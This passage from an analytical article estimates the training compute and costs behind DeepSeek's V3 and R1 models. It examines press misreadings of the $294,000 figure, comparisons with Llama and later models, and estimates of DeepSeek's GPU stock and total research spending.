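The longest answers probably accounted for most of the lost time. At 16 steps per round, the run had 650 rounds of answer-writing, which averages about 18 minutes per round over 198 hours. At 50 tokens per second, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. If just one answer in each round ran to the cap and the rest of the system waited for it, the waiting would add up to about 143 of the 198 hours, so a cluster could be busy for eight days while doing very little arithmetic. This is only a rough illustration, since the supplement describes a technique for speeding up the longest answers, and some rounds may not have reached the cap.

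The system also had to move one copy of the model out of the chips' memory and load another between writing answers, scoring them and updating the parameters. DeepSeek ran code and checked answers alongside other work to keep these steps from adding time.

Erdil's estimate of seven to eight days was very close to the actual 198 hours, or eight and a quarter days. But he reached it by multiplying too many rounds by an average answer length, while the actual time depended on fewer rounds with very long answers. He also based his estimate on V3's full cluster of 2,048 chips, but DeepSeek used a quarter of that number.

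So the dollar estimate was partly luck. Its main conclusion still holds, because R1's reinforcement learning cost little compared with V3's pre-training, and even less than Erdil thought. But reusing the FLOP figure can mislead. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used the figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which it put at about 20 percent of V3's pre-training computation, to help estimate how much computation OpenAI's reasoning models had used. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which had the disclosed hours to work with, puts R1-Zero at 3.75 percent of V3's pre-training GPU-hours. Its share of the FLOP is only about 0.2 percent.

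### How $294,000 became the price of a whole model

In January, many reports gave V3's cost as R1's. In September, some made a much larger mistake by treating R1's additional cost as the total. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* put the cost at $294,000, using 512 chips. R1's 147,000 GPU-hours and V3's 2.788 million together cost about $5.9 million, twenty times the reported figure, and that total still covers only final runs and the creation of some data.

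DeepSeek's presentation made the error easy to make. Its table is titled "Training costs of DeepSeek-R1" and ends in a "Total" column, but it has no entry for the base model. Unless readers know that R1 was built on V3, they can't tell that about 95 percent of the GPU-hours are in a different paper.

Press coverage then made the $294,000 figure even easier to misread. The Reuters story carried by CTV News set it beside a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about building models from scratch, and the story did not mention V3's cost. It also reported that R1 had trained for 80 hours in total, which leaves out the 198 hours for R1-Zero. Even the *Nature* news article in Scientific American, which correctly added some $6 million for the base model, ran under a subheading that said DeepSeek had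 made its "market-shaking LLM for $300,000". The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* warned that the figure excluded V3.

The total also omits preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters and older A100 chips.

### What the reviewers could check

R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, which gave the $294,000 figure an authority that V3's figures never had. Some of that authority was deserved. According to the heise online article *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek submitted the cost and hardware figures as part of the review. The published paper also states the batch sizes, which were needed to find the errors in Epoch AI's estimate. Kambhampati told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its methods.

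But the cost is still DeepSeek's own figure. Nature's reviewers examined the manuscript and questioned its authors, but they did not audit the logs of the run. They could also have tested the released model's abilities, but that would not have shown how many hours the 512 chips ran. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, by an AI governance researcher who published a critique of the study, complains that the supplement counts the training questions without saying exactly where they came from. The critique also questions the paper's claims of cost-efficiency and recommends independent audits.

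At least one set of numbers in the paper doesn't obviously fit together. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions. Guo and colleagues say this amounted to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a collection of 208,000 questions. The supplement's training data table lists about 80,000 for mathematics, coding, science and logic, the kinds of question on which R1-Zero trained. There may be a simple explanation, such as the table describing a later version of the data. An auditor with the logs could quickly resolve the discrepancy.

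Outsiders also have much less evidence for checking R1's reported GPU-hours than they had for V3's, because reinforcement learning has no usual range of speeds to compare them with. If R1-Zero had taken 200,000 GPU-hours, its utilization would have been a little under 1 percent instead of 1.7 percent, and nobody could have told from the paper alone which figure was more likely.

Repeating the run would be a better check, and at around $200,000 it would cost far less than repeating V3's pre-training. The base model and most of the recipe are public. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who also reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that other laboratories' replication attempts suggest the recipe works. Those attempts support DeepSeek's account of how R1 learned to reason but, as with V3, a rerun can't confirm the hours DeepSeek declared.

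## Was V3 too capable for the compute reported?

V3 was probably not too capable for the compute reported. It is better than many people in 2024 expected from a model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but other developers have since built models at least as good with about as much compute.

V3's performance still matters as evidence because it could in principle reveal the one falsehood that the arithmetic can't. If DeepSeek had halved both the tokens and the GPU-hours in its report, the two figures would still be consistent with each other, but V3 would perform as well as its real training had made it.

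### Why the result looked suspicious

For a fixed training method, more compute improves a language model at a fairly predictable rate. Researchers usually track this with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Practical abilities also rise with compute, but less smoothly. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared Epoch AI's compute estimates with the length of the tasks that models can complete, and found that ten times the compute went with tasks about five times as long.

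A sceptic could turn this reasoning around and argue that DeepSeek may have used more compute than it admitted. Meta had more chips than DeepSeek and plenty of good engineers, yet it needed more compute to train weaker models. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eleven times V3's total, over 30.84 million GPU-hours. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that V3 nonetheless showed "substantial improvements" over it. Llama 3 70B is closer to V3 in size. Training its 70 billion parameters on roughly 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice V3's total, and Epoch AI found that it and its later versions did significantly worse than V3 on benchmarks.

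This is a reasonable argument, and anyone can download the three models and test them. But it holds only if Meta and DeepSeek trained with equally efficient methods. Developers keep finding better algorithms or data that let them reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this software progress. If a model looks too capable for its reported compute, the figure may be false or the training methods may be unusually efficient, and an outsider can't determine which from the model's scores alone.

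Llama 3.1 405B was also easy to match. In December 2024 Meta announced that a new 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.3, performed about as well as the 405B on many tests. According to Lambert, Meta made it by improving the post-training of its existing 70B base model. So Meta had roughly matched a model pre-trained with six times the compute, without a new pre-training run.

### What DeepSeek did differently

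An efficient training recipe can give more capability per FLOP or more FLOP per dollar, but only the first can explain why V3 took fewer GPU-hours than Llama. Meta's chips each averaged about 342 trillion useful FLOP per second over all of its GPU-hours, about the same as V3's chips, so DeepSeek's GPU-hours were low because V3 needed far fewer FLOP.

That rules out 8-bit arithmetic as the explanation, although press accounts often listed it among DeepSeek's tricks. Using 8-bit numbers makes each operation faster but doesn't reduce the number of operations the model needs. In the Nvidia benchmarks on Llama 3 405B, it raised the speed per chip by a factor of about 1.6. Rounding errors can disrupt training, but DeepSeek's technical report put the resulting difference in loss at under 0.25 percent in tests on smaller models. For V3, the extra speed roughly made up for the time lost in moving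 data between experts.

The mixture-of-experts design probably contributed most. V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B in which to store what it learns, but uses less than a tenth as many on each token. Using all 671 billion parameters on every token would take eighteen times as much arithmetic, but would presumably produce a better model, so the gain from the design is much smaller than eighteenfold. Researchers measure this gain by training a sparse model and a dense one with the same number of active parameters and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. Lambert's colleagues at Ai2 did this for their small model, OLMoE, and found that the sparse version needed about a third as many FLOP as the dense one. Its training time fell only by about half, because sparse models run less efficiently on the chips.

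It is unclear whether the same factor of three applies to a model of V3's size. Some improvements help more as training runs get larger, so a small experiment may not show how much they would help a large model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which sparse experts give a gain of 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵.

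It is less clear that compressed attention reduced the compute needed to train V3. As a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token, and V3 stores this record in compressed form. SemiAnalysis put the reduction at about 93 percent. This saves a great deal of memory when customers use the model, though it requires some extra arithmetic, and it has little direct effect on the cost of pre-training. It may have helped indirectly, because compressed attention gave better results than two common ways of saving memory in DeepSeek's ablation experiments for the earlier V2 model, although Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those results. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, which helps a model learn more from the same text.

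The quality of the training text could matter as much as the architecture, but outsiders know least about it because DeepSeek did not publish it. An older forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. It compares three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short description. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter saw no obvious algorithm in the Gopher paper that would explain this, so the most likely cause is the data. The factor of ten is only a rough guide because it comes from an informal analysis of one benchmark. Text written by stronger models could have a similar effect, but whether DeepSeek trained on such text is a separate dispute.

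The gap with Llama 3.1 405B can therefore plausibly be explained. If sparse experts gave V3 the threefold gain that Ai2 measured, everything else would have to supply a factor of nearly four, or slightly more given V3's better scores. That is a large factor, but well within the range that data alone seems able to produce. However, nobody has published an experiment that measures how much each cause contributed to V3's lead.

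### Was V3 on the existing cost trend?

In January 2025 Amodei argued that V3's cost needed no special explanation. He compared V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier, rather than with Llama. He estimated that the cost of a given capability had historically fallen about fourfold a year. In a passage quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models calls for more chip sanctions*, he said a model as good as Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o should by then cost a third or a quarter as much. He thought V3 was worse than either and allowed another factor of two for that, so a model of V3's quality should have cost about an eighth as much as the American ones.

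Eight times $5.6 million is $45 million, which is consistent with the "few $10M's" that Sonnet had cost. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, which was a little expensive for its date. Amodei therefore concluded, in a passage Willison reproduced on his blog, that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

Amodei's fourfold rate matched other estimates. The think tank CNAS had already projected that the cost of training to a given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year, with cheaper hardware included. SemiAnalysis cited the same rate for algorithms alone. The factor of two for V3's weaker performance has much less support, since Amodei gave no calculation for it. He also relied on a cost for Sonnet that no outsider could check, so he was comparing one company's statement with another's.

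*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gives a later, more systematic estimate of the rate, which is somewhat higher. It uses the overlap in the tests that models had taken to place many models and benchmarks on a single scale. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given point on that scale fell by a factor of about six each year. Either rate can be applied to the two Llama models.

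| Model | Released before V3 | Its FLOP relative to V3 | Expected saving at 4× a year | Expected saving at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8 months | 1.9× | 2.5× | 3.3× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 months | 11.5× | 1.8× | 2.1× |

The trend more than accounts for the difference in compute between V3 and Llama 3 70B, and the surplus could help explain V3's better results. It falls far short of accounting for the difference between V3 and the 405B, since an elevenfold saving would take about 16 months even at sixfold a year. Anyone who took the 405B as the state of the art in July 2024 had good reason to be surprised by V3.

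But V3 was close to trend when compared with Sonnet, so Meta's largest model was probably behind the trend, rather than V3 ahead of it. Meta had chosen a dense design, and companies that did not publish their methods were probably already more efficient. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency.

### What later models showed

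Other developers later matched V3 with similar amounts of reported compute, which suggests that DeepSeek's figure was not impossibly low for the model's quality. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in April 2025, has 22 billion active parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both developers reported better results than V3's on most of the tests they compared. OpenAI said that training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights reasoning model released in August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours, fewer GPU-hours than DeepSeek reported for V3.

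These are also the developers' own figures, though OpenAI, for one, had no incentive to make DeepSeek's accounts look credible. The later models benefited from DeepSeek's published methods (Kimi K2 uses a very similar architecture) and possibly from other models' outputs, so they don't prove that DeepSeek could do the same in 2024. But they make it hard to argue that a model as good as V3 must have taken ten times the reported compute.

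Comparisons with closed models are much weaker, because their developers rarely disclose compute. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected records for 62 systems. All 35 with open weights had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones had none, including every closed model from 2026. People who thought V3 was suspiciously cheap next to American models were often relying on guesses about those models.

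Those guesses seem to have been too high. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates had typically overstated the compute behind Claude models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same that day and added that some had taken considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Willison (2025) had earlier relayed a correction from another writer. Anthropic had contacted that writer to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

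One careful outside estimate shows how such errors build up. Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, working mainly from prices and likely hardware rather than benchmark scores. After Kaplan's article, in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he lowered his guess for the active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, and for the training text from 120 tokens per parameter to 60. Compute depends on parameters times tokens. Because he set tokens as a multiple of parameters, lowering the parameter count also lowered the token count, so the two modest changes together cut the total by a factor of four, to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

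Kaplan's statement concerns models two years newer than V3. Like DeepSeek's figure for V3, it rests on the company's word, and Anthropic has released neither weights nor logs. The statement is still useful evidence about how well outsiders estimate compute. If people who follow the field closely overestimate the compute behind strong models, then the objection that V3 was too good for its compute was weaker than it sounded.

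The charge was weaker still for R1, because reinforcement learning can raise scores a lot with little compute. Kaplan's data, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), include three Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) that had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149, against 137 for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had the better loss. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* likewise estimated that the reasoning training behind a version of o1 took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. R1's large improvement over V3 is therefore consistent with the tiny amount of extra compute that DeepSeek's disclosures imply.

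### From a score to a compute estimate

Suppose an outsider knows only that V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B and came out five months later. To estimate V3's compute, they would start from Llama's and divide by the efficiency gained since:

compute = 3.8 × 10²⁵ / (yearly gain^(5/12) × recipe advantage)

The yearly gain covers progress across the whole field. The recipe advantage is how much more efficient DeepSeek's methods were than Meta's, beyond what five months of ordinary progress would give. An advantage of 1 means the methods were equally efficient after allowing for that progress, while 10 is about the size of the gap between Gopher and the two later families on HellaSwag.

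| Assumed yearly gain | Estimate with a recipe advantage of 1 | Estimate with a recipe advantage of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6× | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10× | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The highest estimate is about sixteen times the lowest. At V3's reported speed and $2 per GPU-hour, the two estimates correspond to $39 million and $2.4 million. The same scores would suggest that DeepSeek hid at least three quarters of its compute if the training recipes were equal, but that it overstated its compute if its recipe had a tenfold advantage.

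Over such a short period, the yearly rate matters much less than the recipe. For newer models, the rate is also a serious problem because it may change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. More compute, better methods or both could produce such a change, and an outsider who extrapolated the old trend would miss it.

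Benchmark scores can therefore reveal only a very large understatement of training cost. If DeepSeek had claimed to have trained V3 for $50,000, about a hundredth of the figure it reported, readers would have been right to disbelieve it, because no plausible training recipe could have produced V3's scores on that budget. They could not have detected a threefold understatement from the scores.

Outsiders could not tell from V3's performance whether it had been trained on twice the reported number of tokens. V3 saw 400 tokens per active parameter, while the usual rule for making the best use of compute in a dense model is about 20. At 400, another 14.8 trillion tokens would bring only a modest improvement. To detect that improvement, an outsider would need a scaling curve for DeepSeek's own recipe, drawn from smaller models of the same design trained on known amounts of the same text. Nobody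 outside the company can draw that curve without the training data.

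## How much computing lay behind the final run?

V3's final run probably accounted for between a tenth and a third of the computing DeepSeek used to develop the model. At the assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the whole project would have cost roughly $17 million to $58 million. The range is based on other laboratories' experience, since DeepSeek has never published a total. The much larger figures that circulated in early 2025, from $500 million to $1.6 billion, are estimates of the company's yearly budget or its stock of hardware, not of V3's cost.

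### What the figure leaves out

Experiments are probably the largest use of computing that V3's reported total leaves out. Laboratories test ideas on small models first so that few full-size runs fail. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert describes thousands of runs at 1 to 7 billion parameters as common practice, and he is sure that DeepSeek did the same. The computing these runs needed depends mostly on how many tokens each one used. At the speed V3's chips reached in pre-training, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 100 GPU-hours, so a thousand such runs would add less than 4 percent to V3's total. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 34,000 GPU-hours, and 82 such runs would match V3's total.

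Post-training takes trial and error too. Lambert's team at Ai2 fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe for Tülu 3, its set of post-trained models. A table like DeepSeek's would count only the last of them.

DeepSeek also built V3 on earlier work. heise online cites V2, the previous model, and compressed attention, which DeepSeek reportedly took months to develop. The early R1-type model that supplied V3 with training data had its own costs, as did any American models whose answers ended up in the data. DeepSeek's statement that it never had to roll V3 back covers only the official run. If an earlier attempt had failed and the company had started again with another design, the table would not include the failed attempt.

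Multiplying a rental price by the hours of one run also leaves out the cost of staff and of chips that sit idle between experiments or while somebody fixes a bug. V3's technical report lists 139 technical authors, and SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's staff at about 150.

The released weights don't show how much computing came before the final run. Each training run changes only its own copy of the parameters. When DeepSeek abandoned an experiment, it didn't carry that copy forward, and usually kept only a decision, such as to use 256 experts per layer. Anyone can read that number in the configuration file, but the file doesn't show whether DeepSeek chose it on a hunch or after two hundred trials. Reusing an earlier model's weights or training on its outputs can leave traces in the new model, but they don't reveal how many GPU-hours the earlier model took. The papers describe some of the experiments,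 such as the tests of 8-bit training on smaller models, so outsiders can work out a minimum. To estimate the total, they have to look at DeepSeek's chips and spending.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate

SemiAnalysis published the best-known estimate on 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's record loss in market value. It believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It also said that DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s, a later chip for the Chinese market with much less computing power. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek shared the chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the two used them in several locations for trading, research, training and serving customers.

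SemiAnalysis put the capital cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, having first given $1.3 billion, and the cost of operating them at $944 million. It was "confident" of a much lower figure, that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. heise online reported the full breakdown behind the $1.6 billion, which covers 60,000 chips because it includes an older generation:

| Chip | Number | 16-bit arithmetic speed relative to an H800 |
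|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 32% |
| H800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| H100 | 10,000 | 100% |
| H20 | 30,000 | 15% |

The speeds come from Nvidia's specifications. Weighted by them, the 60,000 chips do about as much arithmetic as 28,000 H800s.

SemiAnalysis offered little public evidence for the count. It introduced the numbers with "we believe" and referred readers to its Accelerator Model, a paid product, for the detailed analysis. It also mentioned that DeepSeek had advertised jobs with access to tens of thousands of GPUs, but the A100s and H800s alone would account for that. Its other evidence was that Nvidia had made over a million China-specific chips in nine months, which shows that DeepSeek could have found H20s to buy, but not that it bought 30,000.

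The oldest part of the stock is the best documented. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a translated magazine profile by 暗涌Waves, reports that High-Flyer invested 1 billion yuan, about $150 million, in a cluster of roughly 10,000 A100s. That is less than a tenth of the $1.6 billion.

The estimate's arithmetic is mostly plausible. Dividing $1.6 billion by 60,000 gives about $27,000 per chip, including its share of a server, which is reasonable for a mixture of H100s at around $30,000 each and cheaper chips. The $500 million minimum is also plausible, since 20,000 H100s and H800s at $30,000 each would cost $600 million.

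SemiAnalysis does not say what period the $944 million covers. If it were a yearly cost, running each chip would cost about $1.80 an hour, but Patel and Nishball's later figure for both owning and running an H100 was only $1.42 an hour. The $944 million therefore has to be a total for several years, and adding all of it to DeepSeek's annual costs would overstate them. If it is spread over four years and added to the cost of the servers, the total comes to about $1.21 per GPU-hour.

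The number of H20s is harder to accept. The total of 50,000 Hopper chips includes 30,000 H20s, but SemiAnalysis described H20s as on order. If many had yet to arrive, DeepSeek had closer to 20,000 Hopper chips at the end of January 2025. Chips delivered after V3's release could not have contributed to it.

SemiAnalysis also argued that the January paper left out R1's computing because the amount would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than it publicly suggested. DeepSeek's September figures, which include the creation of the fine-tuning data, describe training on only 512 chips. These are the company's own numbers, so they don't refute SemiAnalysis's argument, but they make it less plausible because they contain no sign of undisclosed GPUs.

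### The founder's figure

A much lower number, apparently from Liang Wenfeng himself, emerged in July 2026, when a transcript of his May meeting with investors leaked. In the extracts in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he says that DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to about 20,000 H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two.

If so, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H-series chips before the spring of 2026. But the Hopper chips alone that SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek had more than a year earlier come to about 24,500 when weighted by speed. Without any H20s, they would still come to 20,000, at least twice what Liang's remark allows.

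The transcript is a weak source, especially for numbers. In a report carried by Fortune (2026), Bloomberg said it had not verified the document. An institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed it to 李 and 温 (2026) for *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, but DeepSeek did not reply to them. According to 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋*, speech-recognition software produced the text and an AI system tidied it, and a note in the file warns that some figures may be wrong. 姚 searched for the original recording and found none. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* also gives 20,000, but it draws on the same transcript and so does not confirm the figure independently.

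Even an accurate transcript might not completely contradict SemiAnalysis. Liang may have left out High-Flyer's machines, which SemiAnalysis included. He also had reason to understate the total, because he was asking for money to buy chips and DeepSeek was suspected of holding banned hardware. Still, the only figure attributed to someone who would know is well below SemiAnalysis's, and 50,000 looks more like an upper limit than a best guess.

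It is hard to dismiss $1.6 billion of servers as beyond High-Flyer's means, even though the fund paid for DeepSeek without outside investors and its A100 cluster had cost a tenth as much. Yicai Global reports that Liang put 20 billion yuan, somewhat under $3 billion, into DeepSeek's 2026 funding round. Some of that wealth may have come after R1's success, so the investment doesn't show what he could spend in 2023 or 2024.

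### Owning chips and using them

A count of chips isn't enough to work out how much computing any one model took. A year has 8,760 hours, so even a modest cluster supplies far more GPU-hours in a year than V3's final run needed.

| Chips | GPU-hours in a year | V3's final run as a share | Time to supply 2.788 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 17.9 million | 15.5% | 57 days |
| 10,000 | 87.6 million | 3.2% | 12 days |
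| 50,000 | 438 million | 0.6% | 2.3 days |

These figures assume that every chip runs all year, which no company achieves. DeepSeek also couldn't have trained V3 in 2.3 days on 50,000 chips, because an H20 does much less training in an hour than an H800, and chips in different locations can't exchange data fast enough to train one model together. Lambert thought the 2,048 H800s were probably DeepSeek's most effective cluster for pre-training, and that many of its other chips were elsewhere or had slower connections.

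A large stock of GPUs therefore doesn't contradict the declared hours, and SemiAnalysis's own cost figures fit the declared cost quite well. At $1.21 per GPU-hour, the final run would have cost about $3.4 million, less than DeepSeek stated, if every chip was always in use. If the chips stood idle half the time, the run would have cost $6.7 million. SemiAnalysis called the $6 million figure "wrong" as a measure of what the model had cost, but nothing in its estimate suggests that the final run took more hours than DeepSeek reported.

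The stock of GPUs sets an upper limit on the computing DeepSeek could have done before V3's final run. With 10,000 H800s running for a year, it could have done experiments using thirty times as much compute as that run. This limit is too high to be much use as an estimate, especially since the same machines were also used for trading shares and answering customers' questions.

### Lambert's yearly budget

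Lambert made two estimates, and people often quote only the larger one. He guessed that pre-training experiments for V3 had used two to four times the computing reported in the paper. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $11 million to $22 million, or $17 million to $28 million with the final run included. These figures leave out the R1-type model that generated training data and anything else DeepSeek was working on.

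The larger estimate covers a year of running the whole company. Lambert thought this would cost closer to $500 million than to the widely quoted $5.5 million, and perhaps over $1 billion for a company in the United States. He valued the chips at more than $1 billion, assuming $30,000 each, which implies about 33,000 H100s. He also estimated electricity and staff at more than $10 million a year each.

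These items fall short of $500 million. In the leaked transcript, Liang writes off Nvidia chips over five years, so $1 billion of chips would cost $200 million a year. Lambert's minimums for electricity and staff bring the total to about $220 million. Salaries could add a lot more, since $10 million shared among 139 people is only $72,000 each, and SemiAnalysis had heard of offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates. Lambert admitted that he knew little about business costs in China, so his $500 million is best taken as an order of magnitude. He also didn't know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips. According to 李 and 温, Liang told the investors that the company had built all its clusters itself.

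SemiAnalysis's figures come to a similar amount, about $640 million a year, based on $2.5 billion for four years of servers and operation. The two estimates aren't independent, because Lambert took his highest chip count, 50,000, from Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis article. Lambert also recorded the count as the equivalent of 50,000 A100s rather than H100s, although an H100 does about three times as much arithmetic.

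### How other companies divide their computing

A better way to estimate the computing behind the final run is to look at what share of research computing other companies spend on final runs. Epoch AI worked this out for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubled the research cost to $2 billion and brought the total to $5 billion. It then estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost roughly $500 million.

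Roughly a tenth of the money went into final runs. The estimate is 9.6 percent, but it would be 12 percent with no doubling of the research cost and 8 percent with a three-year spread. The cost of GPT-4.5 adds much more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The cost of that model alone therefore ranges from $130 million with all the low values to $1.2 billion with all the high ones. The investor documents also dated from September 2024 and used projections for the last months of the year.

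Better data has since come from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending on computing for research and development when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in the Epoch AI study *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 22.6 percent of the $141 million MiniMax had spent in a year and 12.3 percent of the $216 million Z.ai had spent. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from a video model whose cost is very uncertain. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, which is probably too low because the total still includes video research. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending leaves out computing on machines it owned.

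Applying each share to V3 gives a rough total for the project:

| Basis | Final run's share | GPU-hours in all | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Chips busy for a full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, experiments at 2× | 33% | 8.4 million | $17 million | 950 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 12.3 million | $25 million | 1,400 |
| Lambert, experiments at 4× | 20% | 13.9 million | $28 million | 1,600 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22.7 million | $45 million | 2,600 |
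| OpenAI | 9.6% | 29.0 million | $58 million | 3,300 |

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes that a final run may take a fifth or less of a project's computing, which would put the computing cost of the whole V3 project at $28 million or more.

Even if V3's final run took as small a share of research computing as OpenAI's did, DeepSeek could have developed V3 with the equivalent of 3,300 H800s running all year, or 6,600 at half use, as the last column of the table shows. Both figures are far below 50,000. If DeepSeek spent $500 million on research computing in 2024, V3's final run took about 1 percent of it, far below the share at any of the three companies. More likely, much of any such budget went to other models, serving customers, trading and chips bought for later, or the budget was smaller.

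There is good reason to doubt that OpenAI's share applies to DeepSeek. A company at the frontier has to find out what works, while one behind it can read papers, hear rumors, train on a stronger model's outputs, or just know that something is possible. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected followers to spend relatively less on experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly drew no firm conclusion from three companies. DeepSeek is also hard to classify, because it followed OpenAI in reasoning models but developed its own form of attention and much of its own training software, which takes experiments that nobody else has done.

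DeepSeek was also more focused than OpenAI, whose research spending covered video as well as text. Some research requires little computing. In the transcript, Liang says that work on chains of thought needs ideas and very few chips, which is consistent with R1's small declared cost.

The final run's share of computing can also change quickly within one company. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably used more for GPT-5's development as a whole, because its research budget was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion a year. Someone who multiplied the computing for GPT-5's final run by the 2024 ratio would have concluded that OpenAI's research had shrunk.

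All these ratios also measure money rather than computation. Chips sit idle more during research than during a final run, so experiments that cost nine times as much as the final run do less than nine times the arithmetic. This makes no difference to DeepSeek's total budget, but it means the last columns of the table can't be converted into FLOP at V3's pre-training speed.

DeepSeek's financial accounts may eventually replace such comparisons. Analysts expect the company to list its shares soon, according to *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026). A prospectus that went back to 2024 could show what DeepSeek spent on computing that year, although High-Flyer may have paid for much of the hardware and kept it on its own books.

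### What matching DeepSeek would have cost

DeepSeek was honest about its figure, stating what it excluded right after the table. Final-run hours are also the correct basis for comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta's total leaves out its experiments too. Lambert thought it "deceptive" to price a model from its final run alone, but he called the same measure very useful for judging how efficiently a laboratory trains.

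The figure was still a poor guide for an investor or a government that wanted to know what it would take to match DeepSeek. $5.6 million would have rented the chips for one attempt, but left no money for the experiments that made the attempt likely to succeed or for the people who could run it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) had already given a fuller account, which included hardware, energy and research staff for experiments as well as final runs. DeepSeek gave no such account for V3, and didn't indicate in its caveat whether the missing part was half the total or nine tenths.

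The estimates above suggest that a laboratory that rented its chips and already employed capable engineers would have needed tens of millions of dollars for computing, plus salaries. A laboratory that wanted to own a cluster like DeepSeek's would have had to pay about $61 million for the 2,048 chips before it began. Building something closer to DeepSeek as a company, with enough hardware to work on several models at once and serve the public, would have cost hundreds of millions.

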